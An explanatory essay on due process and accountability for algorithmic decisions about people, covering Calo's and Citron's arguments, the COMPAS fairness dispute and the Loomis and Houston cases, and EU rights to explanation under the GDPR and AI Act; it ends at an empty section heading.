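# Due process and accountability when AI helps make consequential decisions about people

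## What did Calo ask, and what does due process require?

Courts, public agencies and companies use software to help decide who waits for trial in jail, who keeps a disability benefit, who gets a loan and who gets a job interview. These decisions are consequential, meaning that they materially affect a person's liberty, income, credit, work, housing or health care. Many of them follow procedures older than computers, in which a judge gives reasons, an agency sends a notice or a claimant appeals. The people who wrote those procedures assumed that a human official would make the decision and could explain it afterwards. That assumption may fail when a program supplies part or all of the decision.

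In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked how people should design systems that "make or help make consequential decisions about people". The paper surveys AI policy, from weapons to taxation, and Calo says it "tees up questions" but "does not purport to answer them".

### Calo's question and its three parts

Calo separates this question from a related one he calls inequality in application, where products work worse for some groups than for others. His examples include camera software that wrongly detected a Taiwanese-American blogger as blinking, and a translation engine that linked engineers with men and nurses with women. One common cause is training data with too few examples of a group. Inequality in application raises policy questions about what counts as good practice in reducing bias, which laws or standards would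 make firms adopt it, and how to spread AI's risks and benefits evenly.

Consequential decisions raise a further issue because the person affected often already has a right to a particular procedure. The US Constitution, for instance, requires due process from government, and European law gives people some rights to human involvement and, though this is disputed, to an explanation. The two problems overlap, as Calo concedes, but solving one does not solve the other. For example, a program could be equally accurate for every ethnic group and still end someone's benefits without any explanation.

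Calo first asks for a list of what a procedure is meant to achieve. Without that list, nobody can judge whether an automated replacement is adequate. The list is hard to write because the aims conflict. Calo points to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which call for proceedings that are at once "just, speedy, and inexpensive". Calo also cites the Sixth Amendment, which gives a criminal defendant the right to a speedy trial, but also to a lawyer, to witnesses and to confront accusers, all of which take time.

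Next comes the choice of which aims a machine can serve. Calo doubts that three features of criminal justice can carry over at all:

- lenity, the rule that courts read criminal statutes narrowly (the Supreme Court once refused to stretch a stolen-vehicle law to cover aeroplanes);
- prosecutorial discretion, a prosecutor's freedom to decide whether and what to charge;
- executive pardon.

He also suggests that human dignity may be a reason not to let even a well-designed machine decide to take someone off life support. Another doubt is that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, may find that two things go together without finding a cause, which makes its output a poor basis for a search warrant or a finding of fact. This doubt could weaken as techniques change, but greater accuracy would not remove the doubts about pardon and life support, because those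 are about who ought to decide.

The remaining part is the practical work of designing and vetting real systems. By 2017 there was wide agreement that such systems should be fair, accountable and transparent. Calo thought the discussion neglected efficiency, since a perfect process achieves little if it reaches only a handful of people a year. Accuracy matters too, because rolling a die to set prison sentences would be transparent and free of demographic bias, but nobody would call it fair. Researchers had already measured cases in which making a system more transparent or less biased made it less accurate. Designers must then either find a system that does well on every value or settle on a trade-off that society will accept as valid, though how society would show its acceptance is left open.

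Later in the essay, Calo discusses obstacles to accountability. Many systems are proprietary, and their owners have little reason to let outsiders examine them, even though a defendant may need such an examination to contest a risk score. Calo lists three legal barriers: trade secret law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a federal anti-hacking statute), and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking digital locks.

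Many of the systems in dispute are simple. Some are statistical scores such as COMPAS, which rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10, and others are lists of eligibility rules written in code. Calo therefore assumes no minimum level of sophistication. Trade secrecy can hide a simple program as effectively as a complex one, and someone who loses a benefit needs reasons just as much whether the decision came from a weighted checklist or a neural network.

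### Notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decider

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Procedural due process requires a fair procedure but doesn't guarantee a correct result. A fair procedure usually includes notice of the proposed action, the reasons for it, a chance to respond, and a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome.

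How much of each a person gets depends on the situation. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and the most demanding version it describes comes from an earlier case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). There the Court held that before a state cuts off welfare it must give the recipient:

1. timely notice with detailed reasons;
2. an opportunity to confront adverse witnesses and to present evidence and argument orally;
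3. the option of bringing a lawyer;
4. an impartial decision-maker;
5. a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing;
6. a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them.

A single software system can make several of these harder to satisfy. For example, a score from an undisclosed formula is hard to reconcile with the fifth item, because neither the claimant nor the hearing officer can say what rule produced the score.

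All this binds only government, a limit lawyers call the state action doctrine. Nahmod Law (2015), a legal blog, explains that the Fourteenth Amendment applies to the states and the Fifth to Congress, while the Thirteenth, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude, is unusual in also applying to private persons. The article *State Action Doctrine* gives the usual justification that a constitution exists to create and restrain a government, which can then control private conduct through ordinary statutes.

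So a bank does not breach the Due Process Clause when it refuses a loan because of a secret score, and neither does an employer whose software rejects an applicant. The applicant has a right to reasons only if a legislature has created one. Congress can do so, most obviously through its power over interstate commerce. A person affected by a program's mistake may therefore have constitutional rights if a public agency used the program, but only whatever rights a statute provides if a company did. An agency that buys the program from a private vendor still owes due process, because the agency still makes the decision.

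### *Mathews v. Eldridge*, and a benefit cut by software

Eldridge, a disabled worker, had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his medical reports and wrote that it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed by letter. The agency stopped the payments, and Eldridge sued, arguing that he should have had a *Goldberg* hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two and set out three factors for deciding how much process is due:

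- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that more procedure would cost.

On the first factor, the Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, though it admitted that a claimant could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing. On the second, it considered written medical reports a reliable basis for decision. The parties' reversal rates ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions, depending on what they counted, and the majority treated such figures as relevant but not controlling. On the third, it observed that the cost of hearings for everyone might reduce the money available for deserving claimants. Justice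 Brennan, in dissent, called the majority's view of the hardship speculative. He noted that after the benefits stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family slept in one bed.

In an invented case, a state agency uses a program to conduct its disability reviews. Ms Ward, who receives $1,500 a month for a spinal injury, learns by letter that her payments will stop because she "no longer meets the medical criteria". Nobody tells her that the program treated a gap in her clinic visits, which arose because her clinic closed, as a sign of recovery.

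Under *Eldridge*, her private interest is serious but weaker than a welfare recipient's. A year's wait would leave her $18,000 short. She would recover the money if she won, but a person who qualifies as unable to work can hardly earn it in the meantime.

Ward's case differs from Eldridge's on the second factor. The Court approved the procedure of the 1970s largely because, before ending anyone's benefits, the agency disclosed its tentative view, its reasons and a summary of the evidence, opened the file to the recipient's representative, and invited a reply. Ward had none of these protections, and she cannot rebut an inference she has never heard of. One more line in the letter, stating the inference, would have let her reply with proof that the clinic had shut, so the probable value of the safeguard is high.

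The cost of giving specific reasons depends on how the agency built the system. If the program records which facts and rules led to each result, printing them is cheap. If it does not, the agency must rebuild part of the system and may object to the expense. Even so, Ward has a strong claim to specific reasons and a chance to reply in writing before the payments stop. She probably has no claim to a full oral hearing at that stage, which Eldridge sought and was denied.

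The Court said that due process rules respond to the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That remark takes on a new meaning when software helps make the decisions. Unlike a caseworker's slip, which is an exception, a faulty line of code repeats the same mistake in every file that contains the same fact.

### Citron's argument about code

Nine years before Calo's essay, the law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines the basic structure of American administrative law. Agencies decide individual cases through adjudication, which gives the person affected due process. They set policy for many people at once through rule-making, in which the agency publishes a draft rule and takes and answers public comments instead of holding individual hearings. A program that decides benefits does both at once,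 often without due process or public participation.

Problems start when programmers translate law into code. In Citron's example, federal food stamp law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit, which would create a harsher policy that no legislator had approved and no member of the public had seen. Something similar happened in Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. Some denied help to people who qualified, and at least one gave food stamps to students who didn't qualify. The state's food stamp error rate was about 2.9% before the system launched and 7.4% a year after, compared with a national rate of 5.5%.

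Automation can also deprive people of the notice and records they need to appeal. Citron found that some systems ended benefits without warning and others sent notices that gave no reasons. The Colorado and Texas systems kept no audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind each step. Citron imagines a woman who stays with her sister for two weeks, then lives on the street, and finds that the computer does not class her as homeless. A caseworker may have misunderstood the stay, which would be a factual mistake for her own hearing to correct. Or the code may define homelessness wrongly, which would be an unlawful rule affecting everyone in her position. Without a log, she cannot tell which to contest. A human hearing officer may also miss the error, because people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

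Citron also thinks courts will miscalculate the *Mathews* balance, because a court that looks at one claimant counts the whole cost of a procedure but only a small part of its benefit. Suppose an expert would charge $100,000 to find the fault in the program that cut off Ms Ward. That looks excessive against her $18,000. But if the same fault has affected 2,000 people, the cost is $50 each, and correcting the code benefits every later case at almost no extra cost. The argument is a good one where many people are affected by the same fault. If someone mistyped Ward's date of birth, the expert's work would help nobody else, and it may be impossible to know which kind of error it is before paying.

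Citron's own remedies are meant to catch shared faults earlier. She says agencies should test a system on invented cases with known correct answers before launch and after every change of policy. They should also keep audit trails, publish source code except where security forbids it, train hearing officers about automation bias, and make those officers explain in writing how far they relied on the computer. She holds that a person, not software, should decide where a law provides that an official "may" act, or lets people plead circumstances that no programmer could anticipate. This helps answer the second part of Calo's question.

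Discretion lets in an official's prejudices, and Citron's answer is that software can list the factors to consider and require the official to record the weight given to each. Officials also bent the rules long before computers, and she cites research on front-line welfare offices that made their own policy this way. Code applies such changes uniformly and conceals them. Her evidence comes mostly from systems that had failed badly enough to attract auditors, reporters and lawsuits, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often. Milder faults may be common and go unnoticed, since Colorado's wrong rules were discovered largely because there were so many.

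## Was the COMPAS risk score unfair, and could a defendant challenge it?

Citron's invented test cases work for benefits software because the law already defines the right answer. A score that predicts crime is harder to check, since nobody knows on the day of an arrest who will reoffend. Researchers must wait to see who does, count the mistakes and decide which kind matters most. The dispute over COMPAS, the 1-to-10 score for criminal defendants, began with such a count in 2016. That year a Wisconsin court also decided whether a judge could use the score when its maker kept the formula secret.

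### What reporters found in Broward County

The count appears in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by reporters at the non-profit news organisation ProPublica. They chose Broward County, Florida, because officials there used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office fulfilled their records request with the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of 400 randomly selected cases.

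The reporters defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk because, according to the company's guide for users, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. Their error tables cover 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were black or white.

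| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share labelled higher risk (the false positive rate) was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, the share labelled low risk (the false negative rate) was much higher for white defendants. So the mistakes tended to hurt black defendants and help white ones. The gap in false positive rates remained when the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk, at 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

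When the reporters also compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and the same later outcome, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This is weaker evidence than the table because COMPAS also uses information the reporters did not have, such as drug use and criminal associates, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

### Northpointe's reply, and two meanings of fairness

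Northpointe rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, saying the reporters had ignored the difference in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. Northpointe measured fairness by predictive value, the share of people labelled higher risk who did reoffend. The two groups' predictive values were 63% and 59%, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers with no stake in COMPAS, mostly agreed with Northpointe. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they reported that police rearrested 73% of white and 75% of black defendants in the high band, and 29% and 35% in the low band. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the scales for people on probation or parole, so testing them on people awaiting trial was unfair. That is a reasonable point, but it is at least as strong a criticism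 of Broward County, which was using the scales on people awaiting trial.

ProPublica replied that the results look different from the defendant's point of view. Of the black defendants, COMPAS put 59% in the higher-risk group, and 51% reoffended. Of the white defendants, it put 35% in that group, and 39% reoffended.

Both sides read the same table correctly on the main point, but they were asking about different people. A judge who reads a score wants to know how likely this person is to reoffend, which predictive value measures. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being labeled higher-risk anyway, which is the false positive rate.

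The measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's reporters confused them in their replies. In one they wrote that 45% of black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified. In fact, 45% is the share of black defendants who did not reoffend but were labelled higher risk (805 of 1,795). Of the 2,174 black defendants COMPAS labelled higher risk, 37% did not reoffend, compared with 41% for white defendants. In a technical reply, ProPublica also wrote that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score, which its own table contradicts. A higher score raises the odds of reoffending more steeply for white defendants, but their odds start lower.

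### Why a score cannot be fair in both senses

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disagreement has a mathematical cause. Let p be the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Among N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

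FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's data, 1,901 of 3,696 black defendants and 966 of 2,454 white defendants reoffended. If a score had a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 for both groups, each group's false positive rate would be 0.4 times its ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders. That ratio is 1,901/1,795, or 1.06, for black defendants and 966/1,488, or 0.65, for white defendants, so the false positive rates would be about 42% and 26%.

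Race enters that calculation only through the base rates. The score flags more people in the group with more reoffenders. If the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, that group also has more wrong flags and fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of those people is wrongly flagged.

A designer could equalise the error rates instead. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 35% for each group, the high-risk label would be right for 66% of the black defendants who received it and 55% of the white ones. A judge who knew this would have reason to give the label less weight for a white defendant.

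Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- among people given, say, a 30% risk, 30% of each group should turn out to reoffend;
- people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups;
- people who do reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

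A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions is nearly true. The proof does not depend on who or what produces the scores, so judges estimating risks by hand would face the same conflict.

Under the theorem, Northpointe can blame base rates for the existence of a gap but not for all of its size, because a more accurate score would have a smaller gap. In the worked example, raising the predictive value to 0.8 and cutting the false negative rate to 0.2 would lower the false positive rates to about 21% and 13%.

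How much the gap matters depends on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives one penalty to people labelled high risk and a lighter one to everyone else. If the label added ten months in jail, black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve an average of 4.5 extra months at the false positive rates ProPublica reported, and white defendants in the same position would serve 2.3. If the label led to a place in a treatment programme, a false positive would do less harm, and missing a reoffender might be the worse mistake. Statistics cannot settle this kind of trade-off, which Calo said society would have to accept as valid.

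### Errors in the data

ProPublica's data contained an error that both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues missed when they reanalysed the same files. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The reporters had removed those people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. This wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

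The correction lowers the base rates to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the predictive values to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they count only people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the others. ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's position is slightly weaker, since the gap in predictive value grows from four points to six, and close to half of the people labelled higher risk had no new arrest within two years.

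Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, which correcting the dates cannot fix. Some people reoffend without getting caught, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that rearrest rates reflect how the criminal justice system behaves as well as how defendants do. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black defendants will have a higher measured base rate even where conduct is the same, and a score that predicts those arrests will look accurate. The Broward data cannot show how much of the difference in base rates arose this way, and that uncertainty affects Northpointe's measure of fairness as much as ProPublica's.

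### Eric Loomis's challenge

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, tried to contest his COMPAS scores. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for the sentencing judge included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. In the same report, corrections officials had written that nobody should use the scores to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in refusing probation. Loomis got six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

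Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and his case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He argued that the score violated due process because its secrecy kept him from checking its accuracy, it judged him as a member of a group, and it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments, with no dissent.

On secrecy, the court agreed that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought his case was different because he had the same COMPAS report as the judge. It showed his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, such as twelve earlier arrests, and he could dispute any of those answers. But he could not see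 how COMPAS weighted the answers or turned them into a score, because Northpointe treated that as a trade secret.

This reasoning covers only errors in the input data. Loomis could have shown that he had ten arrests instead of twelve, but he had no way to show that the formula gave arrests too much weight or that a programmer had made a mistake. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

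The claim about group data failed because the score was only one of several factors. The justices accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. Someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has a record of violating supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The justices expected judges to disregard a score that did not fit the defendant.

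The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, again because the formula was secret. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex. ProPublica's data lend some support to the court's view on accuracy. Broward County did not use Northpointe's separate version for women, and 47.5% of women rated high risk there reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men.

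The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every background report that contains a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

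- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the score works;
- the scores identify groups, and cannot identify a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

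The court cited ProPublica's study, then less than two months old, among the research supporting its warning about minorities. The warning calls for caution, but neither the judge nor the defendant can tell from it whether a particular score is wrong.

Loomis lost because the sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". The judge gave that explanation only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and it seems inconsistent with his original list of reasons. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* describes the ruling as paradoxical because a secret score seems to have no purpose if a court may use it only when the sentence would be the same without it. The ruling does leave the score some purpose, since judges may consult COMPAS when they look for low-risk offenders to keep out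 of prison or set the terms of probation. But a defendant will struggle to prove that a score affected the sentence if the judge denies it.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the decision but complained that the court did not understand the tool. The justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked, she wrote, but "few answers were available". She thought the court was wrong to reject Northpointe's offer to file a brief, and she would have required judges to discuss a score's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. Agencies in New York, California and Florida have also used COMPAS.

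### The Houston teachers

A month before that refusal, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas took a much stricter view of secret scores in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a dispute about jobs. Houston's school district rated teachers partly with software from the company SAS, which compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores.

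SAS kept its formula secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not do so either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. Each score also depended on everyone else's. The district told teachers that it would not correct an individual mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' ratings.

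The judge followed an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples were destroyed. A federal appeals court had held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves. By the same reasoning, a general description of the scoring method was not enough for the teachers. The district objected that due process did not entitle anyone to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge replied that the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". A company can therefore keep its formula secret, but an agency may then be unable to use the resulting scores to fire people.

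The district also made the argument that had worked in Wisconsin, that the score was only one factor among several. The judge did not believe it, given the district's targets and written policy. That difference in the evidence explains part of the contrast with *Loomis*, where the Texas judge described COMPAS as a "non-determinative factor." The two courts also disagreed about what checking a score involves. The Wisconsin court found it enough that Loomis could see the result and correct the answers that went into it, while the Texas court found that teachers needed a way to verify the calculation, which gave their jobs more protection on this point than Loomis's liberty had received.

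The Texas ruling allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial, without deciding whether Houston had broken the law. It dismissed the other claims, including the claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Education Week (2017) reported that the district settled before trial that October, paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using unverifiable scores as a basis for firing teachers. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the local union's president said the practice was over because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

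## What does a right to an explanation give a person?

The Houston teachers wanted enough detail to recompute their scores. A rejected loan applicant often needs to know only whether the lender had its facts right and what would have changed its decision.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 40 on this formula:

score = 20 + 0.8 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

Ms Hofer, an invented applicant, earns €40,000, and her file lists two missed payments. She scores 20 + 32 − 20 = 32, so the lender refuses her.

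A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to come out the other way. Hofer could receive two:

- with one missed payment on file instead of two, she would have scored 42;
- with an income of €50,000, she would have scored 40.

If Hofer has missed only one payment in her life, she can learn from the counterfactual about payments that her file contains a mistake and that correcting it would get her the loan. She could learn neither from a general statement that "payment history matters", because that is true of almost every lender.

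The choice of counterfactual also matters. If a lender told Hofer only that earning €10,000 more would have changed its decision, that would be true, but she would never learn of the error.

Neither statement shows whether the formula is justified. The formula gives one missed payment the same weight as €12,500 of income. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often people with missed payments fail to repay, which Hofer cannot learn from her own file. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue similarly that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that the law should require "justifiable" AI.

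Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals as a legal tool in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They appeal to companies because a lender can find them by rerunning its model on altered applications, without publishing any code. Counterfactuals may still reveal some of what the lender wants to keep secret. From the two scores above, Hofer could work out both weights in the formula. She could not if the lender said only that she would have been approved, and a few counterfactuals reveal little about a model with hundreds of inputs.

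### The European right, and how courts settled it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who calls this "a version of algorithmic due process". Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who asks must also receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

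Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears instead in Recital 71. Recitals form the preamble of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but create no rights by themselves.

Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017), predicted that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final law left it in the recital. They also argued that "the logic involved" must mean a general description of the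 system, because the phrase appears in the rules on what companies must disclose when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain. On that reading, Hofer could learn that the lender counts income and missed payments, but not why she scored 32. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

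The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since decided most of this in two rulings. In the earlier case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan because SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the items it used and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

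The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's final step counted, the lender would have to explain a score without knowing the formula, and SCHUFA would not have to explain anything. The Wisconsin judges in *Loomis* had accepted a score as harmless when it was one factor among several, but the Court of Justice looked at how much the score mattered in practice. It did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score, so lenders who weigh it against other evidence may still escape Article 22.

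*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet resisted her request for the reasons, citing trade secrets among other defences. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach its result. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main consumer organisation, stresses that the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must be detailed enough for the person to use her other rights, such as contesting the decision.

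The Court suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is a counterfactual explanation. A complex formula or a description of every step in the computation would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests in the particular case, a procedure with no equivalent in Loomis. National law may not require secrecy to prevail in every case.

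The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign network EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in credit and employment, and that human intervention could become a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the changes appeared to have been dropped from the first compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could not start until Parliament had agreed its own. In mid-November, Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the package as a proposal, so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

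Another part of the Commission's proposal could affect explanations more directly, because people obtain an Article 15 explanation by making an access request. EDRi says this part would let companies refuse, delay or charge for a request if, for example, they believe the person has purposes other than data protection. If Hofer wanted her explanation for a lawsuit against the lender, the lender might have grounds to refuse.

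### Article 86 of the AI Act

A loan officer who reads a score and then makes up her own mind may fall outside the GDPR's rules, because the decision is not solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more of these cases. As the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out, a person can ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" if:

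- the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act;
- the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree;
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The annex also includes systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes one category, which the law firm Steptoe describes as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities. National or EU law can add other exceptions.

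The right still applies when a human is involved in the decision, but it may be weaker. Recital 171, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" a system's output, and a bank may argue that its staff relied mainly on something else. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A fully automated refusal therefore falls under the GDPR, and Article 86 matters most when a person uses a system's score to make the decision.

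Hofer's lender might also avoid the Act's requirements because the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. A formula whose weights a manager chose by hand may not qualify, though one whose weights came from statistical training on past loans is more likely to.

It is unsettled whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier delayed parts of it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended Article 113, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting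 date.

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed. The Commission addressed this in December 2025 in slides for national governments, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It said that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 "may already apply" but has no practical effect. The Commission was describing its proposal, and the adopted amendment does not mention Article 86.

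The Commission's reading is the stronger one, because Annex III takes its legal effect from Article 6, which also exempts some of the systems on the list. A refused applicant could still answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The Commission's slides do not bind judges, and only a court could settle the point before December 2027. For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

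Even after that date, Article 86 may not require some lenders to explain their decisions. The amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a scoring system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid the duty indefinitely. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the designs do not change.

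### The American duty to give reasons

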